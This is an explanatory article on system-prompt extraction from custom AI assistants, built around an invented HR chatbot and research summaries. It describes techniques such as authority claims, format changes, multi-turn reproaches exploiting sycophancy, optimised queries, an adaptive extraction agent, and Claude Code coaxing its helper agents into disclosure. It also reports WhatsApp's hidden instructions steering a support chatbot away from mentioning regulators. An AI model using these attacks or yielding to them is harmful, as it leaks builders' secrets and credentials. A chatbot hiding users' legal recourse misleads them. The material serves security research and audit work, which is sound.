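# Extracting and auditing the hidden contents of custom AI assistants

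## What does a custom AI assistant contain, and who may see it?

A custom AI assistant is a general language model that a person or organisation, called the builder, has configured for other people to use. The builder writes instructions for the model, often uploads documents, and sometimes connects it to other software, but does not retrain the model itself. OpenAI's "GPTs" are the best-known kind. Builders assemble them on a configuration page and can offer them to the public in a store. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, put their number at three million. Many companies set up support chatbots in much the same way.

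People who use a custom AI assistant normally don't see its instructions or documents, though some users, competitors and thieves would like to. Obtaining this hidden material by chatting with the assistant is called extraction. Security researchers and hobbyists have spent several years working out how much an outsider can extract, while builders have tried to stop them.

### One assistant, from configuration to answer

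The personnel department of Larkfield, an invented company, wants an assistant to answer employees' questions about pensions, health insurance and leave. Larkfield is the builder. Wu and colleagues describe the configuration page on OpenAI's platform as having four parts: instructions, knowledge, capabilities and actions.

The instructions become the system prompt, the text that a builder or provider places before the conversation. Larkfield's is about a page long and sets the adviser's role and tone. It contains a rule against mentioning the company's hardship fund unless an employee asks for it by name. It also contains a confidentiality instruction, which tells the model not to reveal its instructions or files. Someone in the department has also pasted in the password to the leave database, intending to move it later.

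Larkfield uploads two files under knowledge. One is the benefits handbook, which every employee already has, and the other is a detailed comparison of health insurers that Larkfield licenses from a consultancy. Capabilities are the platform's built-in tools, and Wu and colleagues list web search, image generation and running Python code. Larkfield ticks the box for running Python code, which gives the adviser a code sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it can run programs and open files. Actions are connections to outside services, and Larkfield adds one that looks up how much leave an employee has left.

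An employee on 42,000 a year asks what it would cost her each month to raise her pension contribution from 4 to 6 per cent. The platform puts together an input for the model, with the system prompt first and her message after it. A retrieval step searches the two files and copies the passages that best match her question into the input, in this case a paragraph on how Larkfield matches contributions. The model writes a short program to work out 2 per cent of 42,000, which is 840 a year, or 70 a month. The sandbox runs the program, and the platform adds the result to the input. The model then replies that the change would cost her 70 a month before tax. The answer is harmless, but the input the model used to produce it included the system prompt, with its password and its rule about the hardship fund.

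### One stream of text

The model receives text from Larkfield, the platform and the employee as a single sequence. The platform marks each stretch with a role, such as system, user or tool. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, describe these labels as conventions that don't correspond to any separation in the model's architecture. In an ordinary database, a program checks the user's permissions before it hands over a record, and rewording the request does not change the check. No comparable check is made between a system prompt and a model's reply. The model has to process the prompt in order to follow it, so its input contains both Larkfield's password and the line that is supposed to protect it.

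Providers can train a model to treat the labels as a ranking. This trained tendency is called the instruction hierarchy. System instructions outrank user requests, and both outrank text from documents or tools. The ranking only matters when two instructions conflict, as when an employee asks to read the prompt and the prompt contains an instruction to keep it private. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2024. Wallace's group observed that models often gave a builder's text the same priority as text from strangers, and showed that training on conflicting instructions makes models more robust.

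More robust models can still fail, and researchers have offered two explanations. In Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' summary, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to role confusion, in which models infer who wrote a passage more from how it sounds than from its label. Zverev and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the lack of any intrinsic separation between instructions and data. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that a well-trained model will usually follow a confidentiality instruction but is not guaranteed to.

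The builder's instructions do not always rank highest, either. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) found signs that OpenAI supplied GPT-5 with a hidden prompt alongside his own system instructions. He presumed that OpenAI's prompt took precedence over his, and wrote that he would be much more comfortable with it if he knew exactly what it contained. Larkfield could likewise keep its instructions from its employees while being unable to see a hidden prompt from its own provider.

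### What an outsider can reach

Wu and colleagues work out what an attacker could access or influence from three positions. An ordinary user can only send messages. Someone who controls a web page that the assistant fetches can insert text into the conversation through that page. Someone who can add documents to the knowledge files can plant text that the assistant will later retrieve. Larkfield's employee is an ordinary user, so she cannot open the system prompt, the files or the tools directly. But she can influence how the assistant uses its tools, and whatever retrieval or a tool returns enters the conversation, which shapes the next reply.

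A black-box test uses only what an employee can send and receive. The tester cannot see the configuration or the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Such tests look for disclosure, which is any output that gives a user protected content. The adviser might repeat its prompt word for word, paraphrase it, or reveal half a sentence. An employee who compares enough answers may also work out that the adviser avoids discussing the hardship fund, and so learn the rule without seeing its text.

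A model can produce a plausible but false system prompt, and a black-box tester cannot check it because only the builder has the real prompt to compare it with. Researchers avoid this problem by building the assistant themselves. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues wrote a system prompt around a random 16-character code, told each model to protect it, and counted a disclosure only when the model output the exact code. A planted secret makes the verdict objective, but they acknowledge that models may handle a meaningless string differently from a salary table or a customer's address.

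### Why builders want secrecy

For a builder who competes in a store, the instructions may be most of the product, since every rival can use the same underlying model. Wu and colleagues showed how easily such a product can be copied. They wanted to test defences on popular GPTs, which they could not edit, so they rebuilt a number of them from the information they had extracted and added the defences to the copies. A competitor could rebuild a GPT the same way and sell the copy.

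Larkfield has no such rival, but it is worried about the insurers' comparison. We can suppose that its licence lets the adviser answer questions from the document but bars Larkfield from distributing it. An assistant that reproduced it chapter by chapter would then put the company in breach of contract. Larkfield has a stronger claim to keep the comparison secret than to keep its own instructions secret, because the comparison belongs to somebody else.

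Nobody decided to put the password in the system prompt, so nobody decided to keep employees from reading it there. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives system prompt leakage its own entry in its 2025 list for language-model applications. In the passages that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues quote, OWASP warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that nobody should use one as a security control. It tells builders to keep out database credentials and API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another), among other things.

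The warning about security controls would apply if Larkfield wrote into the prompt that only managers may see executive pay. The model would then be acting as the access check, which would work only as long as the model prioritized that instruction over whatever an employee typed. OWASP's position allows Larkfield to keep its prompt private, but not to build anything that depends on that privacy.

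### Why users and researchers want disclosure

The first argument for disclosure comes from the hardship fund case. An employee in debt asks the adviser what help is available and gets a polite, accurate list that leaves out the fund. Nothing in the answer would lead her to suspect the omission.

A real case of this sort became public in October 2026. Dan Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, describes how his privacy company, Redact, found text in WhatsApp's help pages that browsers did not display. His team then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. The page on deleting an account had a block for users who had lost their phone or number. It listed the waiting periods for automatic deletion, up to 365 days for inactive accounts in the United States, and instructed the chatbot not to recommend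 contacting any data protection authority or regulator. A block on another page instructed the chatbot not to refer to privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR once a user had mentioned a lawyer or a court, even if the user had brought those laws up. WhatsApp's European privacy policy tells users that they can complain to a regulator.

Wired reported the find. WhatsApp told the magazine that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, that a bug had exposed them, and that it wanted the chatbot to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. By 18 October the blocks were gone from every page. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) adds that the company's spokesman did not say how long the text had been exposed or whether other companies' chatbots had picked it up.

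The text was in the source code of public pages and the Internet Archive kept copies, so nobody had to extract it, and its wording is about as certain as such evidence gets. Its effect on users is much less certain. TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste* points out that Redact documented rules prepared for the chatbot, not conversations that took place. Saltman himself calls most of the blocks harmless. According to Infobae, one barred the chatbot from mentioning features that WhatsApp had not yet released. Another, according to TecnoAndroid, barred it from suggesting that a minor give a false age. It is also reasonable to stop a support chatbot from giving legal opinions. Hiding a regulator that the company's own policy names is harder to defend, and only someone who had read the instructions could have raised that objection.

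Instructions and documents are separate in the Larkfield example, but the WhatsApp notes were embedded in help articles. Their code label included "LLMInclude", which suggests that WhatsApp's software fed them to the model along with the articles. Builders' instructions can evidently appear in documents as well as in a system prompt, so a tester who looks only for the prompt may miss them.

Providers give general-purpose chatbots instructions of this kind. *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), a notice from the German research centre RC Trust, describes a Washington Post article by Kevin Schaul that let readers edit system prompts and watch the answers change. According to *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, in.gr's Greek account of the article, the prompts came from Asgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist in Iceland who had persuaded the most popular chatbots to reveal them. They ranged from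 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot.

Most of the rules concern personality or company policy, but a few are political. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a rule against relying on Musk's opinions when a user asked for its own view on a politically contested subject. In.gr reports that after Grok produced an antisemitic tirade in July 2025, xAI deleted a line that had encouraged it not to fear offending the politically correct. A provider can make such changes without retraining the model, and users who cannot read the prompt can only guess from the answers that something has changed.

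Johnson's archive is one of several. It holds about 250 files from twelve laboratories, according to Billions Network's unsigned essay *The instructions behind the machine*. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues mention public collections that cover Cursor, Replit and more than thirty other products.

Some providers publish their prompts, so in.gr overstates when it says that AI companies do not make them public. OpenAI posted the base instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, its programming tool, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They run to more than 3,500 words and twice ban irrelevant talk of goblins, raccoons and pigeons, according to TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica. The same ban appears among the rules that in.gr cites, so for this product outsiders can compare a circulating text with OpenAI's own. Anthropic began publishing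 the prompts of its Claude chat applications in 2024, and Willison (2026) has tracked the changes between the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. However, a provider that publishes the prompt for one product may not do so for another. OpenAI posted its Codex instructions, but Willison had wanted it to document its GPT-5 prompt too.

Users seem to want more transparency about system prompts. RC Trust summarises a 2026 paper by Anna Neumann, Yulu Pi and Jat Singh, who analysed 1,309 real system prompts and ran user studies. Of the participants, 89 per cent wanted greater transparency about system prompts and 79 per cent wanted some form of control over them. The participants gave up nothing by asking for transparency, so their answers are weak evidence of how much they value it, but they do show that few of them are content with the present arrangement.

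Much of the disagreement over secrecy and disclosure arises because the two sides have different content in mind. Hardly anyone argues that employees should have Larkfield's database password, and Larkfield would struggle to explain to them why the assistant must not mention the hardship fund. But a single confidentiality instruction covers the whole prompt, so the model withholds both the password and the hardship-fund rule if it obeys, and may disclose both if an employee persuades it not to.

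## How do testers get an assistant to reveal its instructions?

Larkfield's adviser can keep its instructions private only if the model correctly identifies who wrote each part of its input and recognises when an answer would disclose protected text. An employee who poses as the adviser's developer is trying to mislead the model about who is writing. If she asks for the adviser's guidance as a checklist in Portuguese, she hopes the model will treat the request as ordinary formatting and translation and not connect it with the confidentiality instruction.

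*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts extraction techniques by a distinction that Wei and colleagues drew in 2023. Some techniques exploit a gap in training, where the model learned to refuse plain requests for its prompt but not the same request in an unusual format. Others exploit a conflict between aims. Providers train a model both to be helpful and to respect restrictions, and a persuasive request appeals to its helpfulness.

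### How a model decides who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put forward the role confusion account in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each in the markers for five different roles: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its reply. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which markers surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same in every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

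The researchers tried the classifier on a conversation about gardening. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85 per cent probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83 per cent with no markers, and 85 per cent when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's. Writing in the style of a reasoning model had the same internal effect as the reasoning marker, and the style outweighed the marker when the two conflicted. Across four models, text in a user's style still scored 76 to 88 per cent as the user's when the researchers marked it as tool output.

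Ye and colleagues tested whether this affects behaviour by adding forged reasoning to harmful requests. Across six models, compliance rose from at most 4 per cent to between 17 and more than 80 per cent. When they reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but not the style, the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

They conclude that models resist attacks mostly by recognising familiar ones, and much less by perceiving who is speaking. That would explain why a model can refuse one request for its prompt and grant another that differs only in wording. However, they tested harmful requests and hijacked agents, so applying their conclusion to prompt extraction is an inference. It fits best when the tester pretends to be someone else. An employee who asks without pretending may get the prompt even from a model that has correctly identified her as a user.

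They found that the model's internal recognition of system text declined steadily the further into the input a passage appeared, and that inserting system markers made no difference. If Larkfield put its confidentiality instruction at the bottom of its page-long prompt, the model may treat it as less authoritative than the opening lines.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to an earlier stage of processing. A model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a conventional model, a token has the same embedding whether it belongs to an instruction or a document, so the model has to infer from context which text to follow and which only to process. The paper lists system message extraction among the attacks this contributes to. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had already reported that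 none of the nine models tested had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data.

*ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, which distinguishes them from instruction tokens starting at the model's first layer. Zverev and colleagues scored models on whether they followed a stray instruction when it was placed among the instructions and ignored it when it was placed among the data. The rotation raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. It helped less against users who tried to make the model break its system instructions. These users' success rate fell by 8.6 and 9.4 points on two benchmarks, by 2.7 on a third, and not at all on a fourth.

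Extraction only partly fits this account, because the employee's message is a request that the adviser is supposed to carry out, so Larkfield could not mark it as data. Zverev and colleagues studied only single exchanges in which the designer knows beforehand which text is data, and left general chat assistants to later work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, and adds that separation alone is unlikely to be enough.

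### Asking outright

The simplest technique is to ask for the instructions in a single message. If the prompt doesn't tell the assistant to keep them confidential, it is being helpful by answering. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, got GPT-4 to repeat short prompts sentence by sentence. A less direct version asks the model to reflect on the principles that guide its behaviour, without mentioning any hidden text. Zheng and colleagues call this introspection and report that 33 of their 41 models yielded to a single such request, though their definition of yielding needs scrutiny, as discussed below.

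Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic early test of one-message requests, the *Raccoon* benchmark. They collected more than 48,000 GPTs, drew 200 at random and obtained the instructions of 197. They then tested seven models with 42 handwritten requests, three from each of 14 categories, and ten more that combined categories. They counted a request as successful if the reply reproduced more than 80 per cent of the real prompt's words in the same order.

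When prompts had no defensive wording, every model had at least one request that worked on 84 per cent or more of them. The highest success rate was 99 per cent, for a request that told GPT-4 to begin its reply with words of agreement. Models generate each word based on the words before it, so a reply that starts by agreeing tends to go on to comply. Defensive wording cut the highest success rate to 3 per cent for GPT-4, but only from 95 to 90 per cent for Llama 2. The models all date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the catalogue of techniques is still in use.

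### Changing the form of the text

A tester can also ask for the instructions in another form, such as a translation, a table, a coded message or the missing half of a sentence. This exploits the gap in training that Wei and colleagues described. The model may have learned to refuse when someone asks to see its system prompt but still fill in a form whose fields call for the same content. If Larkfield's employee asks for the adviser's rules as a checklist for new colleagues, the checklist might include the hardship fund.

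Asking for the instructions in a changed form, such as reversed word order or a translation, can also get past a filter that blocks replies containing the original wording. The tester then has to undo the change. Reversing the word order again restores the exact text if the model made no mistakes, but translating back into English may recover the meaning and lose the phrasing.

Each form of request takes only one message to try, but the tester rarely knows in advance which one will work. In tests on prompts they knew, Zheng and colleagues found that presenting the request as part of writing documentation worked best on Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o responded better to a request for JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Wang and colleagues rated splitting a request into fragments for the model to reassemble as generally the least effective of their categories. Templates can also mislead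 the tester, because a model given a field for "refusal policy" may write one even if its prompt contains none.

### Claiming authority

A tester may claim to be the developer, an auditor or a safety researcher. The model cannot verify the claim, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a bare statement can have much of the effect of a real marker of who wrote the text. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to upload a private file, and hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They then ranked the templates by how strongly the model represented the command as the user's. Templates that flatly stated that the command came from the user made up 24 per cent of the total but all of the top 5 per cent. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time in the group where this representation was weakest and 70 per cent of the time in the group where it was strongest.

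Those statements gave text from a web page the same authority as a user's message. Larkfield's employee needs a user's message to have the builder's authority, which Ye and colleagues did not test.

Claiming authority takes no extra messages, but it can backfire. When Zheng and colleagues cited a government standard to Claude Opus 4.5, its reply mentioned the compliance framing and gave only a partial answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 identified itself as an OpenAI model when they claimed authority, but correctly named Microsoft under four other techniques. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, named the right developer only when they claimed authority. Evidently the tester's supposed identity can change what a model says about itself as well as how readily it answers.

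### Building up over several turns

If one message fails, the tester can send another. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, measured how much a second message helps. They gathered 200 short documents from each of four fields (news, finance, law and medicine) and had GPT-4 write a question about each document. Ten models then answered the questions using a prompt that contained task instructions and the two most relevant documents. The first message combined one of the questions with a request to print the surrounding text. In the second, the researchers criticized the model for forgetting to print the text and repeated the request.

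The first message obtained instructions or documents in 17.7 per cent of runs on average, and the second in 86.2 per cent. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.6 to 99.9 per cent. Gemini Pro was the most resistant at the second turn, where its rate rose from 28.7 to 43.2 per cent. On medical questions, its rate fell from 29 to 3 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the jump to sycophancy, the tendency of models to give way when a user challenges them. To check, they tested parts of the attack separately in a smaller set of runs. Second-turn disclosure reached 86.5 per cent when they combined the reproach with a repeated request, and 47.2 per cent when they repeated the request without the reproach. When they skipped the first request and opened with the reproach and the demand, disclosure reached 57.5 per cent. Repeating the request therefore helps by itself, but adding the false accusation makes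 disclosure much more likely.

If anything, the scoring method overstates the first-turn figure. In a small sample that people also labelled, 36 per cent of the first-turn replies that the method flagged were not real disclosures, against 4 per cent at the second turn. A bigger limitation is that the prompts given to these 2023 and 2024 models contained no confidentiality instruction. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues included one in their 2026 audit and found that eight in ten models still leaked.

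Testers can also work gradually over a longer conversation. They might begin with a small question and ask for more step by step, ask for far too much and then settle for part of it, or spend several turns on unrelated help before changing the subject. No single message looks much like a request for the system prompt, and the model has already been cooperating earlier in the conversation. Zheng and colleagues needed six turns of this sort with Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which had refused direct requests.

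Zheng and colleagues needed eleven turns in one run with GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, although they also describe a two-turn success. In the longer conversation, their software posed as a researcher interested in alignment and asked general questions about how developers design assistants. It then asked about the model's own priorities and limits, and in the last three turns requested a complete template. The model supplied one as a fictional example. Zheng and colleagues hold that the template mirrors the structure of the real prompt, but they had no real prompt from this model to compare it with.

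### Queries written by an optimiser

The techniques so far depend on somebody thinking of a good request. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, had a program search for one. An outsider cannot look inside the target's model, so they worked on a stand-in: a model they could inspect, together with a collection of sample system prompts. The program looks for a query that makes the stand-in recite whichever sample prompt comes before it. For a sample prompt p of n tokens and a query q, it tries to make the following quantity small:

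−(1/n) × log Pr(p | p followed by q)

Pr is the probability that the model, having received the prompt and then the query, outputs the prompt word for word. Dividing by n stops long prompts from dominating, and the program sums the result over all the samples. The program then estimates which replacements for each token of the query would reduce the total, tries the most promising ones, and repeats until nothing improves. Searching for a query that recovers an entire prompt at once tends to get stuck. Because a model that has begun to recite a text is likely to continue, the program first aims for the opening few tokens and then extends the target.

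The tester then sends several finished queries to the real assistant and keeps what the replies have in common. Hui and colleagues tried this on 50 assistants on Poe, a platform where 55 per cent of the 7,165 assistants they examined had confidential prompts. They reconstructed 68 per cent of the 50 prompts exactly, compared with 20 per cent using earlier handwritten queries and 18 per cent using queries adapted from methods for eliciting harmful content.

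Nearly all the work is computation on the stand-in, and the target receives only a handful of messages. The method exploits how models continue text, so it can work without the target misjudging authority or meaning. It requires the target to behave like the stand-in. Hui and colleagues reported good results even when the two had different designs, but in Zheng and colleagues' later comparison the method did much worse on GPT-4o than on DeepSeek V3.

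### Agents that choose their own approach

*Just Ask* began with an experiment on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which hands specialised jobs to helper agents. Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code for its system prompt so that they could compare it with its helpers' prompts, and it complied at once. The helpers refused when Claude Code passed on the request, but after the researchers told it to try an extraction strategy, it persuaded them to reveal their prompts. The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens. The extracted text for one helper closely matched in meaning a version that other people had recovered by reverse-engineering the published software.

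The researchers then built an agent to do this to other models. It has 28 techniques, 14 that use a single message and 14 that combine such messages into a conversation. For each attempt, the agent picks a technique, reasons about the target, writes the messages, checks the result and updates its record of what has worked. The researchers fixed the list of techniques by hand, so the agent they call "self-evolving" learns only which ones to use on a given target.

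The agent chooses its next technique with a formula from the mathematics of gambling machines, where a player must choose between a machine that has paid out and one she has hardly tried. It picks the technique with the highest score, which is the technique's success rate so far plus a bonus of √2 × √(ln N / n), where N is the total number of attempts and n is the number using that technique. Suppose that, out of ten attempts, six used introspection and three of those succeeded. Introspection scores 0.5 plus 0.88, or 1.38. Translation was tried once and failed, so it scores 0 plus 2.15. The agent tries translation next, because a single failure is weak evidence against it.

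Zheng and colleagues tested 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that relays messages to many providers. They allowed up to 20 attempts per model and report success on all 41. The average was 4.8 turns for the 12 models they class as closed, 2.4 for the 23 open models, and 1.3 for the six community fine-tunes (versions that outsiders had trained further). These averages understate the number of messages needed in difficult cases such as Phi-4, which took ten attempts, one of them a four-turn conversation.

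They attribute the gradient to commercial investment in safety, and describe the models that needed several turns as mainly OpenAI's GPT family. Their full results fit that description poorly, since only one of the eight models listed with a multi-turn method, GPT-5.2-Codex, is a GPT model. They also list OpenAI's o1 under a multi-turn method in one table and under plain introspection in another.

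The claim of complete success depends on how they measured it. For most of the 41 they had no ground truth, so they counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts and different techniques produced similar descriptions, with an average similarity of at least 0.7. They acknowledge that agreement between answers does not prove any of them accurate. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would cut the success rate to 73 per cent, and raising it to 0.85 would cut the rate to 46 per cent. They graded 68 per cent of the extractions as giving only a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless, and another 29 per cent as containing specific rules. Only Grok supplied actual prompt text.

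A loose description of this kind is little help to someone who wants to copy or attack an assistant, but the details can be useful. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) cites a flaw in the programming agent Windsurf through which attackers could use leaked prompt logic to misuse a tool for reading web addresses and send out configuration files.

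The stronger evidence for the agent comes from tests in which Zheng and colleagues knew the real prompt. They gave each method three attempts to recover a 1,168-token prompt and scored the results by how closely their meaning matched the original. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, but a score of 0.7 does not mean that the method recovered 70 per cent of the text.

| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
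|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised queries from Hui and colleagues | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| Handwritten requests from Wang and colleagues | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| Adaptive agent from Zheng and colleagues | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |

The 2024 list of handwritten requests did best on three of the four models, though only narrowly on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent came first only on GPT-4o, where both older methods had their lowest scores. Its advantage is that it still works on difficult targets, but it needs several attempts to adapt. On Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that simply asked for the instructions scored about 0.80 with either three or ten attempts. The full system scored 0.756 with three attempts, 0.867 with five and 0.889 with ten. Choosing techniques at random took ten attempts to reach 0.867.

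Zheng and colleagues also tested two products whose prompts are public in their source code, with 15 attempts each. The agent scored 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, compared with 0.589 for the handwritten requests. On Google's Gemini CLI, the handwritten requests did better, scoring 0.919 to the agent's 0.872. The agent also reached 0.919 after the researchers added the handwritten requests to its repertoire.

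## How can a tester tell a real disclosure from an invented one?

Suppose Larkfield's employee persuades the adviser to print its instructions. She gets text that describes the model as Larkfield's benefits adviser, with instructions to be friendly and accurate and to refer difficult cases to the personnel department. Larkfield may well have written those lines, but the model could also have invented them, since anyone who had used the adviser for ten minutes could have guessed them. Without access to Larkfield's configuration page, the employee can't tell whether the lines are real or invented.

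### Measuring a match

The founding work on this problem is *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito. They set up the assistants themselves, so they had every original prompt. They used these prompts to measure how often extraction worked, and then to test whether someone without the prompts could have recognised the successful extractions.

The full set for each hidden prompt was 105 requests, made up of five handwritten ones and 100 paraphrases by GPT-4. Every request went into a new conversation, so an earlier reply could not influence a later one. Extracting one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

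They scored the results with two measures. An extraction is an exact match if every sentence of the real prompt appears word for word somewhere in the extracted text. Extra material is allowed, such as an opening "Sure" or numbers in front of the sentences, but a single wrong capital letter or space counts as a failure. An extraction is an approximate match if the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, covers at least 90 per cent of the real prompt.

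Larkfield's rule about the hardship fund shows how approximate match can mislead. Suppose the 14-word rule is "Do not mention the hardship fund unless an employee asks for it by name". An extraction that reads "Never mention the hardship fund unless a worker asks for it by name" has ten of those words in order, or 71 per cent, and fails despite meaning the same thing. An extraction that loses only the word "not" has 13 of the 14, or 93 per cent, and passes even though it reverses the rule.

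Similarly, one prompt in the experiments included an instruction to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The extracted version had "greater than 0.5" and scored 90.9 per cent. Neither measure penalises additions, either. Another extraction scored 90.7 per cent even though the model had added an instruction to write a program.

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on three sets of prompts: 500 synthetic task descriptions, 200 messages people had sent to ChatGPT, and 153 role descriptions like those a builder might write. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the researchers' best guess matched, averaged over the three sets.

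| Model | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7 | 67.9 |
| Vicuna 1.3, 7B | 68.0 | 94.5 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 53.8 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna 1.3, 13B | 74.1 | 93.3 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 42.5 | 94.2 |
| Vicuna 1.3, 33B | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| Llama-2-chat, 7B | 44.6 | 87.0 |
| Llama-2-chat, 13B | 51.5 | 92.3 |
| Llama-2-chat, 70B | 59.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 63.3 | 86.0 |

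These models are long out of date and the prompts had no added defences, so the figures are of little use for judging assistants in 2026. However, the success rate can depend heavily on whether the test counts exact or approximate matches. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna 1.5 has the lowest exact score of the 11 models, 42 per cent, and one of the highest approximate scores, 94 per cent. A claim that extraction "succeeded" on it could therefore refer to either figure.

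### Scoring an extraction without the original

A tester outside the laboratory can't calculate either measure. As a substitute, Zhang and colleagues compared the extractions with one another. Invented text should vary more between requests than copied text, so if many different requests produce the same text, the model is probably copying it, most likely from the prompt.

The researchers trained a small language model to judge an extraction by comparing it with other extractions of the same prompt. Each of the 16,000 training examples contained several extractions of a prompt they knew, with one placed first and the others after it in random order. The model learned to predict what share of the real prompt the first extraction contained. For new prompts, they scored each extraction under eight random orderings of the others and averaged the scores. They chose the extraction with the highest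 average as their guess, and were confident it was real if that average was 90 per cent or more.

The most important measure for a tester is precision, the share of confident guesses that are right. It was above 90 per cent on all three sets of prompts for five of the six models in the main analysis, and 80 per cent for Alpaca-7B.

The score added little on nine of the 11 models. Between 86 and 95 per cent of the guesses on those models were right, so a tester who believed every one would have done nearly as well. The score was more useful on Alpaca-7B, where only 68 per cent of guesses were right.

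Precision also depends on how many of the extractions are genuine. A score might pass 80 per cent of genuine extractions and 20 per cent of invented ones. If 90 out of 100 extractions are genuine, it passes 72 genuine ones and 2 invented ones, for a precision of 97 per cent. If only 10 are genuine, it passes 8 genuine ones and 18 invented ones, and precision falls to 31 per cent. An assistant that rarely reveals its real prompt is closer to the second case, so Zhang and colleagues' precision figures may not apply to it.

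Zhang and colleagues also tested commercial chatbots, asking for the instructions in several languages and translating the replies into English. For one of them, Claude 3 Sonnet, a version of the prompt was already public. The Spanish, French and Portuguese extractions agreed closely with one another and resembled the public version, but they all lacked the same three sentences and contained the same extra one. The researchers think it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the nine days between the dates of the public version and the extractions. That would explain the agreement, but the extractions would also agree if the model skipped the same passages every time, and the missing sentences were all about controversial views and stereotypes.

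Their results for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, are weaker. They describe the extractions as consistent, and all four versions introduce Bard as a large language model from Google. But the Spanish and French versions then list promises about following instructions and using its knowledge, while the German and Dutch versions list kinds of tasks. Bard could have written any of the four without a hidden prompt if it had learned in training to introduce itself.

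### When a model repeats an invention

Agreement between answers doesn't prove that a disclosure is real, because a model can invent the same thing more than once. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this using quiz questions. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer.

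They then tested several ways of spotting errors, including one that treats an answer as suspect when repeated samples disagree. They scored each method by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, with 0.5 equal to chance. The disagreement method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may be ones that repeated sampling cannot expose.

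Evidence from quiz questions applies to system prompts only by analogy, but there is some direct evidence too. In tests where they knew the prompt, Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between attempts correlated closely with accuracy (0.94). However, six of their 41 commercial models never named their real developer, whichever technique the researchers used. A tester who relied on repetition would have recorded those false names as reliable findings.

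A model might invent the same prompt repeatedly because requests for a system prompt tend to call for the same headings, and the model fills them in from the same training. The employee's requests also all reach the adviser in the same setting, with the same company name and subject, which narrows what a plausible prompt would contain.

Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Of the questions on which one Qwen model repeated a wrong answer, only 9.6 per cent led a larger Llama model to repeat the same error. The same reasoning suggests a simpler control than their remedy, which reads a second model's internal activity and is not much use for finding out what Larkfield wrote. If the employee can find out which model the adviser runs on, she can send the same requests to that model without Larkfield's prompt. Any lines it still produces probably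 come from its training. Lines that only the adviser produces are more likely to come from the prompt, though the model may still have made them up to suit a benefits adviser.

Disagreement between responses is no more conclusive than agreement. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) measures consistency and correctness separately, and recommends as much caution about a correct answer that depends on the question's wording as about an incorrect one. This is sensible for factual questions, which a reliable model should answer however they are worded, but it works less well for extraction, where the tester expects most wordings to fail. If 104 requests produce refusals and one produces the real prompt, the disclosure is real even though no other response supports it.

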